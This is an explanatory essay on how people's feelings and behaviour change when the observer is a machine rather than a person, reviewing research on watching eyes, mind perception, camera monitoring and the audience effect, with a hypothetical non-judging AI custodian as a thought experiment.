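# Being watched by machines and by people: what changes when the observer is artificial

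## What an observer does, and what a machine might leave out

People perform, feel and behave differently when they believe someone is watching them. Psychologists have studied this since 1898, when Norman Triplett showed that cyclists raced harder in the presence of others. Scientific American's *How Being Watched Changes How You Think* describes later findings that people under observation give more, cheat less, may start to sweat, and do worse on some memory tasks when a face on the screen looks straight at them. For most of that history the observer was another person, but now it is often a machine. A machine observer here means any artificial system that a person believes is registering what they do, such as an algorithm, a robot, a virtual character or a chatbot. A human audience affects a person in several ways at once, and a machine may do so in only some of them, so it is unclear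 which of the older findings should apply to machines.

A man sings in his kitchen three days in a row, loudly and out of tune. On Monday the neighbour hears him through the wall. She knows the song, thinks he sings it badly, and may say so to the couple downstairs. She can bang on the wall or complain to the landlord, and she will probably still live there next year. On Tuesday she is away, and only a security camera records the singing. Nobody checks its recordings. On Wednesday the camera is off, but a program in his loudspeaker analyses the sound. It identifies the song and measures how far each note is from the melody, but doesn't send the result to anyone.

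Something registers the singing on all three days. What else happens depends on six features that an observer may have or lack:

- It attends: it registers the act, either live or in a recording.
- It understands: it can work out what the act is and what it means.
- It judges: it forms a good or bad opinion of the person.
- It can tell others what it has registered.
- It can act on what it sees, by helping, punishing, rewarding or interfering.
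- It stays: the observation, or the memory of it, lasts.

The neighbour has all six, which is why people tend to speak of "being watched" as if it were one thing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected to the same habit in his own field, the study of accountability. He told Beck (2017) that accountability is "not a single independent variable" and that it depends on who must answer to whom, for what and under which rules.

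### Evidence that the features come apart

Attention and understanding are the easiest pair to separate. In *Feeling Watched*, Muth, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) asked 36 people to imagine an embarrassing moment, such as their trousers splitting as they bent down, in front of each of ten creatures. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' feeling of being watched averaged about 1.5 for the fish, 4.3 for the human infant and 6.7 for the human adult. Every photograph showed the creature looking directly at the participant, so gaze cannot explain these differences. The ratings rose with how well participants thought each creature could reflect on the scene. The result supports the distinction, but the scenes were imaginary, and because no observer was a machine, the study does not show where a robot would fall on the scale.

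Whether judgment matters beyond exposure is a harder question, and researchers on blushing have argued about it since Darwin. *The blushing brain* (Nikolić, di Plinio and colleagues, 2024) describes two positions. One is that people blush because they think about how others see them and realise that the impression may be bad. The other is that blushing is a quick emotional response to social exposure and needs no such thoughts. The researchers recorded young women singing difficult karaoke songs, then played the recordings back to 40 of them in a brain scanner while measuring their cheek temperature. Those who blushed more at their own singing had more activity in areas that the researchers link to emotional arousal, which favours the exposure account. The support is weak, however, because brain areas have more than one function. The researchers had also told participants that other people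 were watching the same videos in nearby scanners, so the experiment cannot show how much anyone would have blushed without a supposed audience.

Moral philosophy also separates looking from telling others. Pomona College course notes on Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1975 article about privacy distinguish rights that limit how people acquire private information from rights that limit what they do with it afterwards. On Thomson's view, someone who points an X-ray machine at a house has wronged the occupant even if they tell no one what they saw.

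An observer's power to act has its own effect on behavior. The sociologist Erving Goffman cites a study of a hospital ward where some attendants saved up tasks for the supervisor's rounds, so that she would find them busy and not give them more to do. They were responding to her power to assign work as much as to her opinion of them. The classic case of an observer who stays is the Panopticon, the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in 1785, in which an unseen guard in a central tower can look into any cell. Because an inmate never knows whether the guard is looking, he has to behave as if the guard always is.

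### The harms, and the loss of a backstage

Observation can have good effects, such as fewer thefts or faster cyclists, but it can also do harm. It can worsen performance, mainly on tasks that a person has not mastered. One long-standing explanation is evaluation apprehension, or unease at the prospect of being assessed. Observation can also cause stress and shame. Singing is enough to induce shame in the laboratory. In *REM Sleep Preserves Affective Response to Social Stress*, participants sang Abba's "Dancing Queen" while headphones kept them from hearing their own voices, and the experimenters later played the recording back to them without the music. Observation can push people towards conformity, because the safest way to act before an unknown audience is to do what it probably approves of. It can also reduce perceived autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own rather than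 dictated by others.

The last harm is the loss of a backstage. The term comes from *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (Goffman, 1959), which treats social life as a kind of theatre. People perform for an audience in the front region, or front stage, as a waiter does in a dining room. In the back region, or backstage, they knowingly and routinely contradict the impression they give out front. There the performer "can drop his front", rehearse, complain, swear and sit badly. Goffman's list of backstage habits includes humming and whistling, so singing in the kitchen fits too.

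A backstage works only if the audience can't see or hear what happens there. Goffman quotes residents of British housing who could hear the family next door through a thin party wall, and one of them felt they had to whisper private things. In broadcasting, he writes, the backstage is wherever the camera is not pointing or the microphone is not live. An announcer can hold the sponsor's product in front of the camera with one hand and hold his nose with the other, as long as his face stays out of the shot.

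Two details of the definition matter for machines. First, a place is front or back only in relation to a given performance. An executive uses his office to impress visitors, but he also loosens his tie there among colleagues of his own rank. Second, people backstage are not necessarily alone. Cooks, stagehands and colleagues are there and see everything, but they belong to the performer's team rather than the audience. The performer still shows some restraint around them, because team members want each other to think them loyal and disciplined. So it is an open question whether a machine in the kitchen counts as part of the audience, a member of the team, or a piece of equipment.

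### The artificial custodian

An artificial custodian is a hypothetical AI that provides for people and observes them at all times, without judging them or telling anyone what it sees. It attends to everything, understands what it registers, and has the power to act. The definition rules out judging and telling, but nobody has shown that a real system could meet that definition.

| Feature | Neighbour | Camera nobody checks | Sound-analysis program | Artificial custodian |
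|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understands | Yes | No | In part | Yes |
| Judges | Yes | No | Measures pitch, holds no opinion of the singer | No, by stipulation |
| Can tell others | Yes | Only if someone opens the recording | Not as it is set up | No, by stipulation |
| Can act on what it sees | A little | No | No | Yes |
| Stays | While she lives there | While the recording lasts | While it runs | Always |

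A custodian that provides for people has to evaluate their situation, if only to tell singing from a cry for help. It may therefore register that the man's notes are wrong, as the program in the loudspeaker does, but by definition it does not think worse of him because of them. "Telling no one" also has to cover any employer, company, state or reviewer who can see or use what a machine observer records. If a technician can open the log, a person can observe the man through the custodian, as through a camera.

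The definition does not obviously prevent the custodian from revealing what it knows through actions that other people can see. If it leaves throat lozenges on the table after a long evening of singing, a visitor can guess why they are there. A strict version of the case would require the custodian to help only in ways that reveal nothing, which might make it a worse provider.

The stipulation also covers only the custodian, not the beliefs of the person in its care. That person may suspect that it has opinions or reports to somebody, and so could feel judged even though nothing is judging them. The case therefore has two versions, one in which people know and believe the terms and one in which they do not. Most of the experimental evidence concerns what people believe.

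If people believe a custodian's terms, it would probably remove the harms that come from judgment or gossip. Harms that come from attention, power or permanence would probably remain, and the custodian might make them worse because it watches everything.

### Machine observers in experiments

No one has built a custodian to test, so the evidence comes from observers that share some of its features. The simplest are pictures of eyes, which record nothing but may make people feel watched. Cameras record a lot but can interpret little of it, and what they mean to people depends on who sees the footage. In one experiment described in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Kiley Seymour and her colleagues had participants watch as cameras were installed to send a live feed to another room.

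Robots share the room with the participant and can turn towards them. Virtual characters appear on a screen or in a headset, and researchers divide them into agents, which a computer runs, and avatars, which a live person controls. The figure can look the same in both cases, so an experimenter can change only what the participant believes is controlling it. Chatbots and automated interviewers ask questions and respond to the answers, so they appear to understand more than a camera does. Algorithmic monitoring uses software to track and analyse a person's behaviour, and related software scores job applicants or supervises online exams. A human or an AI proctor may watch students through the same webcam during an exam.

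None of these fully matches the custodian. A laboratory robot has little power over anyone and is present for only part of a day. Monitoring software at work has power and permanence, but a manager usually reads its output, so unlike the custodian, it can report to others.

### How to read the results

Researchers usually report the effect of an observer as a standardised mean difference, written d or g. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. Suppose one group sings to a robot, another sings in an empty room, and everyone rates their stress from 0 to 100. The robot group averages 56, the empty-room group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 12. Then d = (56 − 50) / 12 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve,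 a d of 0.5 means the average singer in the robot group reports more stress than about 69% of those who sang alone, so the groups still overlap a great deal. The letter g usually means d with a slight correction for small samples.

A confidence interval is a range around such an estimate that reflects its precision. In the invented study, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. With 200 people in each group, it would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.7. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect but does not prove it. A small study that reports "no effect" of a robot may have an interval wide enough to include a large effect.

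A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). In the two experiments by Muth and colleagues, the average correlation between feeling watched and the creature's supposed ability to reflect was 0.90 and 0.88, which is very high for psychology. In the second experiment, each extra point of supposed ability went with an extra 0.85 points of feeling watched (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.90). Participants gave the two ratings one after the other for the same picture, which may have made the ratings more alike, and a correlation alone cannot show which caused which.

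Most of these studies manipulate what participants believe about the observer. In their second experiment, Muth and colleagues did this by showing a one-minute film about clever crows before the same photographs. Such methods suit questions about psychology, but they don't show how a machine affects people who have forgotten it is there or never knew.

Most of the studies also last only minutes. In *Putting the Social in Emotions*, Riddell, Nikolić and Kret (2025) asked just over 200 children and adults to sing for a minute and later showed them the film in a four-minute session, either alone or with two researchers sitting a metre away. The researchers' presence raised cheek temperature and, among the adults and older children, reported embarrassment, but it had no detectable effect on sweating or heart-rate variability. The custodian's observation has no end date, and a four-minute session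 can't show whether people would still blush on the hundredth day of being watched.

The same experiment also lacked an unwatched condition. The participants who viewed the film "alone" had heard on arrival that cameras would record their faces, and a webcam was running while they watched. So the experiment compares a camera with a camera and two people. Across both groups, cheeks warmed by d = 0.52 while the singing played (here the average rise divided by the spread of individual rises, since the team measured the same people twice), but without a group that watched off camera, we can't tell how much of that warming the camera caused. Many comparisons of machines with people have the same gap. If singers are calmer in front of a robot than in front of a neighbour, they might still be calmer alone.

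## Eyes, cameras and the mind people ascribe to an observer

There are two main explanations of what makes a person feel watched. One is that the feeling depends on ascribed mind, the capacity to think, understand or feel that a person attributes to an observer, whether or not the observer has it. The other is that people respond to simple cues, such as a pair of eyes pointing at them, even if they know nobody is behind the eyes. With human observers it is hard to tell which explanation is right, because people have both eyes and minds. A machine can have one without the other. For example, a toy robot may have large eyes but understand nothing, while a program that reads every email in a company has no eyes.

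### Ten creatures and a film about crows

The clearest evidence for ascribed mind comes from the ten creatures in the first experiment by Muth and colleagues. Participants imagined splitting their trousers, throwing rubbish onto the street and picking their nose. Their average ratings across the three scenes, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Creature | Felt watched | Creature's ability to reflect |
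|---|---|---|
| Insect | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fish | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Pigeon | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Cow | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Crow | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Cat | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Human infant | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Human adult | 6.7 | 6.9 |

The two columns rise together, although the infant is a partial exception. Participants thought the infant less able to reflect than the chimpanzee but felt almost as watched by the infant, so a human face may itself add to the feeling of being watched.

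The ratings also changed with the scene. Participants felt more watched by the dog when they imagined littering (4.0) than when they imagined their trousers splitting (2.9), and they thought the dog better able to reflect on the littering (3.1 against 1.9). How much mind people ascribe to an observer seems to vary with the act, and it seems to matter whether the observer would understand the act. If the same holds for machines, a man might feel watched by a program that recognises songs while he sings but not while he picks his nose.

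Muth and colleagues' second experiment tested whether ascribing a mind to an observer causes the feeling of being watched. They showed their film about crows to 36 new participants, choosing crows because people in the first experiment had felt about equally watched by crows and pigeons. After the film, participants rated the crow's ability to reflect at 2.6 on average, compared with 1.7 in the first experiment. They also felt more watched by the crow, with an average rating of 2.9 compared with 2.3. Both ratings stayed roughly the same for the pigeon, which the film didn't cover.

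This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it has weaknesses. The comparison is between two experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to see the film. The second group was also older, by more than five years on average, and the effect remained after a correction for age, but with much weaker statistical support. The film also taught people that crows remember human faces as well as that they are clever, and an observer that remembers may be more worrying than one that only understands.

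Muth and colleagues suggest that people may also feel watched by a robot if they think it has some basic grasp of what others think, but they could not test this because none of their observers were machines.

### Pictures of eyes

Many psychologists have reported that people are more generous, or misbehave less, when they see images of eyes. If this "watching-eyes effect" is real, the mind people ascribe to an observer cannot fully explain why being watched changes behavior, because a picture cannot reflect on anything.

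This research grew rapidly after an experiment by Haley and Fessler, *Nobody's watching?* (2005). Participants played the dictator game, in which one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous partner, who has no say. Some played on a computer that displayed stylised eyespots. Almost twice as many people gave money with the eyespots as without, although everyone was equally anonymous. Participants who wore earmuffs that blocked the sounds of other people seemed to give less, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

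Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, tested the idea in the coffee room of a university psychology department, where 48 staff and students could pay for drinks through an honesty box. For ten weeks, a narrow banner above the price list alternated weekly between a pair of eyes and flowers. The researchers compared takings with the amount of milk used, a rough measure of how many drinks people had made. People paid 2.76 times as much per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes, about 42 pence compared with 15 pence in the weeks with flowers. Takings rose every time eyes replaced flowers and fell every time the flowers returned.

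This striking pattern rests on only ten weekly totals from one department. The researchers did not record who had paid, so a few heavy coffee drinkers could account for much of the difference.

Bateson and colleagues thought the eyes had worked automatically. The human brain has cells that respond specifically to faces and eyes, and these might create a sense of being watched before a person has thought about it. The usual evolutionary version of this idea, called the "evolutionary legacy hypothesis" in *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*, is that people inherit a tendency to react to signs of being monitored as if their reputation were at stake. For most of human history, anything that looked like a pair of eyes probably belonged to somebody who could gossip or retaliate, so on this account a photocopied pair of eyes can affect people even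 when they know it is a photocopy.

A later experiment showed that the effect, if real, is narrower than an increase in generosity. Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, pointed out that Haley and Fessler had found both a larger average gift and more people giving something. Nettle's team gave 118 students £5 each to divide, in a room with posters of either eyes or a university logo. With the eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% without, but the average gift was no larger. This was partly because fewer people gave away more than half of the money with the eyes present (9% against 22%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance). The eyes seemed to push people away from both giving nothing and giving unusually large amounts, which looks more like conformity than kindness.

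The students also rated how anonymous their decision had felt, and the ratings were about the same in both groups. So the posters changed what people did without detectably changing how exposed they felt. This makes the two explanations harder to compare, because Muth and colleagues measured the feeling of being watched, while most research on eye images measures behaviour.

### Conflicting meta-analyses

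In a meta-analysis, Nettle and colleagues combined the results of the seven dictator-game studies published by then, with 887 participants in total, into one estimate. They found that eyes had no reliable effect on the average gift but raised the odds of giving something, with an odds ratio of 1.39. The odds are the number of people who give divided by the number who don't. If 60 in 100 people give without eyes, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying by 1.39 gives odds of about 2.1, so about 68 in 100 would give with eyes.

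Larger reviews then reached different conclusions. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) carried out two meta-analyses and found no evidence that such cues make people more generous. Fradera (2016) gives the figures in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that "Big Brother" eyes boost generosity*. The first meta-analysis covered how much people gave in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and its effect size was 0.03. The second covered whether people gave anything at all in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, and its effect size was 0.13. In a second paper, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) studied moral judgment with two small meta-analyses, each pooling six experiments. The average effect was close enough to zero to be due to chance in one and on the edge of significance in the other.

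Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, expected images of eyes to affect bad behaviour more consistently than good behaviour, because people are especially sensitive to threats. They combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that the images reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%, for example from 20 people in 100 to 13.

These results do not directly contradict each other, since generosity and misconduct are different outcomes. Eyes may make people avoid looking bad but do little to make them try to look especially good. That would fit the £5 experiment's finding about large gifts. It fits less well with Northover's second meta-analysis, in which eyes did not reliably reduce how often people gave nothing, even though giving nothing in front of them also looks bad.

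Dear and colleagues also compared their 35% with the 16% reduction in crime that other reviews had found for surveillance cameras. The two figures come from separate sets of studies with different outcomes, and no study in either set chose at random between putting up a camera and a picture. The comparison therefore can't establish that a picture, which records nothing, deters people more than a camera does.

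The widest review, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), collected 216 effects from 91 articles on all kinds of behaviour. It found that eye cues have a small effect. For how much people did something, g was 0.117, which means the average person in front of eyes would score higher than about 55% of people without them. For whether people did something at all, the odds ratio was about 1.26.

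An effect that small is easy to miss in a single experiment. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* tested moving eyes on a screen and found that 57.3% of participants donated with the eyes and 51.8% without, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But an odds ratio of 1.26 would raise 51.8% to about 57.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. Detecting a rise of that size four times out of five would take roughly 1,200 people in each group, about ten times the whole sample in the £5 experiment. The match could be a coincidence, but it shows that repeated failed replications are compatible with a small real effect, and that the early studies, if they were right about the direction, probably greatly overestimated the size.

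### The defence of the coffee-room experiment

In 2022 Daniel Nettle, one of the three researchers behind the honesty-box experiment, objected to two books that had cited it as a result that failed to replicate. His *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* argues that nobody has tried to replicate it. In the experiment, the task was real, people did not know they were being studied, few others were around to see them, and most people were not paying. The failed replications were mostly laboratory games. Participants in those games know that a researcher is studying them, so they already feel watched and behave well, and a picture of eyes has little further effect. Northover's meta-analysis of generosity covered only such games and left out the honesty-box experiment. Nettle also mentions field studies that kept all four conditions and found an effect, including one on charitable donations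 in a Japanese tavern and a British campaign against dog fouling.

He is right that a failure in a laboratory game does not refute a result from a coffee room. But nobody has attempted a direct replication, so the absence of a failed one is weak support, and the original claim still rests on the same ten weeks. The broader evidence for his conditions is also thin. Wang and colleagues tested whether the size of the effect varied with the type of experiment, age, gender ratio, the kind of image or how long it was visible, and found no significant difference for any of them. (Culture, Eastern or Western, came close to significance for one of their two measures.) Northover argues in *Can images of watching eyes increase generosity?* that confidence in an effect that appears only in certain circumstances should depend on whether researchers can repeat it many times with large samples.

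Van Lange and Manesi (2023), in *Reputation Reminders*, propose that eye images work when they make people feel less anonymous, when few other people are around, when the good deed requires little sacrifice, and when the image appears only briefly. They cite a supermarket experiment in which eyes on charity boxes raised donations by about 60% in quiet weeks and about 30% in busy ones. In another experiment, people behaved better in front of eyes that looked straight at them than in front of averted or closed eyes, which suggests that apparent watching matters, not just the presence of a face.

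If people stop responding to eyes after a few minutes, a machine that watches them constantly from a permanent face would lose whatever influence the face gave it. The pictures of eyes in the coffee room stayed up for a week at a time, but each person presumably saw them only while making a drink.

Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, showed the eyes only briefly to meet the condition about time. They published their predictions and analysis plan in advance and had 355 students divide ten Canadian dollars. Some saw eyespots, some saw a blank background, and some knew that the other participants would see their decision on a board at the end of the session. The eyes did not increase giving or the feeling of being watched. Students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that someone was watching how much they gave. The average was 2.4 with the eyes, 2.7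 with the blank background and 3.6 in the public group.

The public group did not give more either, even though its members felt more observed. If real publicity could not change behaviour in this game, the game may have been a poor test for any effect of observation, and the eyes' failure to increase giving is weaker evidence than it seems. This is also another mismatch between feeling and behaviour, in the opposite direction from the £5 experiment.

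More recent and more varied tests have mostly not supported the effect. *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, published in July 2026, describes two online studies of a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. Eyes did not reliably change how fairly people played, even when people were made more aware of how they appeared to others. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* describes an earlier online dictator game in which flowers, rather than eyes, increased giving. Flowers were also the neutral image in the coffee room, so if they do make people generous, that comparison would understate the effect of the eyes.

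The two explanations would be closer together if pictures of this sort worked only when people had some reason to think they were really being monitored. *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour* suggests this possibility, having found that such pictures had no effect on whether people cleaned their hands before treating a "patient". Van Lange and Manesi describe a campaign against bicycle theft that fits this idea. Thefts on a university campus fell by 62% after researchers put up pictures of staring eyes, but the signs also carried a written warning that someone was watching, which could have deterred thieves without the pictures.

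### A robot's face and a live camera

A 2007 experiment by Terence Burnham and Brian Hare comes closest to combining eye images with machines. They showed some participants images of Kismet, a robot with large, expressive eyes, during a public goods game, in which each player can put money into a common pot that benefits everyone. *"Watching Eyes" Triggers Third-Party Punishment* lists the experiment among those that used robot eyes instead of human ones, and Nettle and colleagues count it as a success for the watching-eyes effect. Burnham and Hare explained the effect as a misfiring of the brain's system for detecting observers when it meets something that looks like eyes.

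If the result is sound, the eyes don't have to be human to have an effect. But we can learn very little from it about machine observers, because the participants were looking at a picture of Kismet. The robot was not registering anything, and nobody had a reason to believe that it was. The experiment is similar to the ones with eyespots and photocopies, and the same doubts apply to it.

*Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) has the opposite problem, since the observation was real but the observer was not a machine. The researchers randomly assigned 54 undergraduates to a watched group of 30 or a control group of 24. Before the task, the watched students saw the cameras in the testing booth, looked at the live feed on a screen in the next room, and signed a form agreeing to the monitoring. They would therefore have believed that a person next door could see them. The researchers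 did not suggest that software was analysing the video.

The task measured how quickly people become aware of a face. Participants looked through mirrors that showed each eye a different image. One eye saw a flickering coloured pattern, which at first dominates what the person sees, while a photograph of a face gradually appeared to the other eye. As soon as participants noticed any part of the face, they pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. The watched group took 3.0 seconds on average and the control group 3.8 (d = 1.08, a large effect). The difference was about the same whether the face looked at the participant or away. The watched group also made fewer mistakes, so they were not faster simply because they guessed more.

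To check whether being watched made people try harder at everything, the researchers repeated the experiment with 42 other people and striped patterns instead of faces. The two groups took almost equally long, 3.81 and 3.86 seconds, and the team concluded that observation specifically affects the way people process faces. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.88 to 0.98 seconds, wide enough to include an improvement as large as the one for faces. The team found that watched people noticed faces faster than other watched people noticed stripes, but it reported no direct test of whether being watched helps more with faces than with stripes.

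The reported anxiety scores are also puzzling. Seymour and colleagues write that they excluded participants who scored above 39 on a measure of general anxiety, but they give an average score of 47.9 for both groups. These problems don't make the main finding wrong, but it comes from one experiment with a few dozen students and needs repeating.

All the students in the watched group knew about the monitoring, yet 24 of the 26 whose answers the team analysed described the feeling of being watched as only mild. None thought it had affected their performance, and their anxiety hadn't risen. Of the 24 controls, 18 also reported at least a mild feeling of being watched, though there were no cameras in the room. So people's reports of how watched they feel may be a poor guide to how observation affects them. This is also a problem for Muth and colleagues, whose evidence consists entirely of such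 reports.

To learn how being watched by a machine affects people, an experimenter would need a third group who saw the same cameras but believed that only a program would ever process the video. Without that group, nobody can tell how much of the 0.8 seconds came from the cameras and how much from the person next door.

### Predictions for more intelligent machines

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied mind perception, or how people decide what has a mind, by asking people to rate the mental capacities of different beings. They found that the ratings fall into two groups. One is roughly thinking, and includes planning, memory and self-control. The other is feeling, and includes pain, fear and pleasure. People usually credit a robot with some ability to think and very little ability to feel, and a baby with the reverse.

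Muth and colleagues asked only about the ability to reflect, which is closer to thinking than to feeling. If that ability is what matters, people should feel more watched by machines as machines seem more intelligent, and a machine that seemed to understand a situation as well as an adult would make them feel about as watched as an adult does. But people may also care whether an observer can be disgusted, amused or disappointed by what it sees. If so, a machine could seem increasingly intelligent and still embarrass people less than a neighbour would, unless they also began to credit it with feelings. The infant in the table made people feel more watched than its ability to reflect would predict, perhaps because people credit infants with feelings, but its human face could explain that equally well.

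The main rival is the "computers are social actors" account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed in the 1990s. It holds that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that the computers have minds. Someone may be polite to a program that talks to them and still say, if asked, that being polite to a program is silly. People respond this way to social cues, such as a voice, language, turn-taking in conversation, or a job that a person normally does. The watching-eyes effect, if real, would be a simple example, but the account doesn't depend on it and covers far richer cues than a drawing.

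On this view, intelligence matters only when it shows in the machine's social behaviour. Suppose the man who likes to sing has two devices in his kitchen. One is a plastic robot with big eyes and a friendly recorded voice, which he knows can't recognise singing. The other is a silent grey box, which he knows understands everything he does. He should feel more watched by the box if ascribed mind matters most, and by the robot if social cues do. Suppose an engineer then gives both devices much better software without changing how they look or act, and tells him about it. If ascribed mind matters, he should feel more watched by the robot than before, and perhaps by the box as well, whereas if only social cues matter, the upgrade should make no difference.

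Intelligence and conversational ability are hard to separate in practice, because machines that become more intelligent usually also become better at conversation. Both accounts therefore predict that a modern chatbot will make people feel more watched than a clumsy one from twenty years ago, so finding that it does would not show which account is right.

The two explanations have different implications for the artificial custodian. If cues such as a face and a voice make people feel watched, its designers could make its constant presence easier to bear by leaving them out. If people feel watched because they ascribe a mind to it, that would help much less, because those in its care would still know that it understood what they were doing, and they would feel more watched the better it understood their needs.

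The film about crows offers a way to test this, because it changed what people believed about the bird while the photograph stayed the same. A similar test with machines would put every participant in front of the same robot, with the same face and voice, and tell a randomly chosen half that it understands what they are doing.

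## Performance and stress in front of people, virtual characters and robots

An observer can also change how well a person does a task, which psychologists call the audience effect. When others are present, people tend to do easy tasks better (facilitation) and hard tasks worse (inhibition). The effect is useful for comparing machine and human observers because an experimenter can measure it with a stopwatch, without asking participants how watched they feel. Researchers have studied it with on-screen characters since the 1990s.

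### Three accounts of the audience effect

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the mere presence of another person makes people more aroused, or generally alert. Arousal then makes them more likely to do whatever comes most readily, which psychologists call the dominant response. On a well-practised task that response is usually right, so people do better, but on an unfamiliar task it is usually wrong, so they do worse. A man who has sung the same song for twenty years should sing it better in company. If he is learning a new song with a similar tune, company should make him slip back into the old one.

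Zajonc thought that other people are arousing because they are unpredictable, so we have to be ready for whatever they might do. On this account, an observer can affect the performer without judging them or even looking. Zajonc and two colleagues later found the same pattern in cockroaches, which presumably aren't concerned about being judged. The cockroaches ran down a straight track faster, and through a maze more slowly, when other cockroaches sat in clear boxes alongside.

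Nickolas Cottrell and colleagues (1968) agreed that arousal strengthens dominant responses but thought the arousal came from evaluation apprehension. To test this, they compared the effect of spectators with that of blindfolded people, who were present but could not evaluate anything. Participants first practised saying nonsense words, some many times and others only once or twice. They then tried to recognise words that flashed up too briefly to read, so their guesses showed which words came to mind most readily. In front of spectators, participants guessed the well-practised words more often than they did alone. Blindfolded people in the same room had no such effect.

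In Henchy and Glass (1968), some participants worked alone in front of a camera, knowing that experts would later judge the film. They responded much like participants who had experts in the room. A camera could therefore have much the same effect as an audience, at least when participants expected people to judge the film.

Baron, Moore and Sanders (1978) argued that the arousal comes from a conflict over attention, because a performer wants to attend to both the observer and the task but can't fully do both. In a later version of the theory, Baron argued that the strain makes people concentrate on fewer things. That helps with a simple task by shutting out distractions, but harms performance on a complex task that requires attention to many things.

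The Stroop task can separate this version from Zajonc's. People see a colour word such as "green" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. The dominant response is to read the word, so on Zajonc's account arousal should make people slower. If observers narrow attention instead, people should find it easier to ignore the word. *An EEG-Based Investigation of the Effect of Perceived Observation on Visual Memory* (Darfler, Cruz-Garza and Kalantari, 2022) describes an experiment by Huguet and colleagues in which the word interfered less when another person was present, and less still when that person was attentive and critical.

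The accounts make different predictions about machines:

| Account | What matters about the observer | A robot in the room that looks elsewhere | A hidden program that scores the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere presence | It might do something unexpected | Effect, if the robot counts as company | No effect |
| Evaluation apprehension | It might lead to praise or criticism | No effect | Effect, if the person cares about the score |
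| Divided attention | It competes with the task for attention | Effect, while the robot is interesting | Effect only if the thought of it is distracting |

The audience effect is small even with human observers. Bond and Titus (1983) combined 241 studies and found that the presence of others typically explained between 0.3% and 3% of the variation in performance, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 for two groups of equal size. They also found that the effect depended surprisingly little on how much reason performers had to fear evaluation. An experimenter would need about 130 people in each group to detect a d of 0.35 four times out of five. Most experiments with machines have between 10 and 50, so they can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate it, as can the small studies of eye images.

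### Getting dressed beside a man who was not looking

The blindfold experiment is inconclusive because guessing words for a psychologist already feels like a test. Even people working alone in a laboratory know the experimenter will see their results. Markus (1978), in *The Effect of Mere Presence on Social Facilitation*, therefore looked for a task that nobody would think of as a performance.

A researcher told 45 male students that they would take part in a group experiment in which everyone had to look alike. Each student took off his shoes and put on large socks, size 12 tennis shoes and a lab coat that tied at the back. After ten minutes the experimenter announced that the rest of the group had not turned up, and the student changed back into his own shoes. Some students were alone in the room. Others shared it with a man who watched them, or with a man who sat facing away and repaired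 equipment. An assistant behind a one-way mirror timed each step, and none of the students suspected it.

| Average time per item | Alone | Man facing away | Man watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own shoes | 16 seconds | 13 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Unfamiliar clothes | 29 seconds | 33 seconds | 34 seconds |

Students handled their own shoes faster and the unfamiliar clothes more slowly when a man was present, and most of the change occurred even when he faced away. The effect was most extreme for the lab coat, which students took off in about 7 seconds when alone, 16 seconds with the man facing away and 19 seconds with the man watching.

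Markus thought it unlikely that the students were just embarrassed by the odd clothes, because embarrassment should have made a man who was watching affect them much more than a man who wasn't. She also doubted that distraction was the cause. A student who gives some of his attention to somebody else should not tie his own shoes faster, unless company also raises his overall attention.

The experiment is good evidence that another person's presence can matter even when that person isn't judging, but each group had only 15 students. With their own shoes, the difference between students who were alone and those beside the man facing away was not statistically reliable by itself. The man could also have turned round at any moment, so he was not quite as harmless as a blindfolded person would have been.

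### Virtual characters with and without a person behind them

If evaluation apprehension causes the audience effect, a virtual character should have more influence when people think a live person controls it. Hoyt, Blascovich and Swinth (2003) tested this with two characters that looked the same to everyone. Participants practised a task until they had mastered it, then did either that task or a new one. Some worked alone, some in front of characters they believed a computer controlled (agents), and some in front of characters they believed people controlled (avatars). Only the avatars made people worse at the new task.

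However, these groups differed in more than their beliefs. *Can Virtual Observers Affect Our Behavior?* (Sterna, Strojny and Rębilas, 2019) reports that, in the avatar group, assistants came into the room, put on headsets in front of the participant and said they were about to join the virtual world. Participants in this group had therefore just met the people who would supposedly watch them, and some of the effect may have come from those people rather than from the characters.

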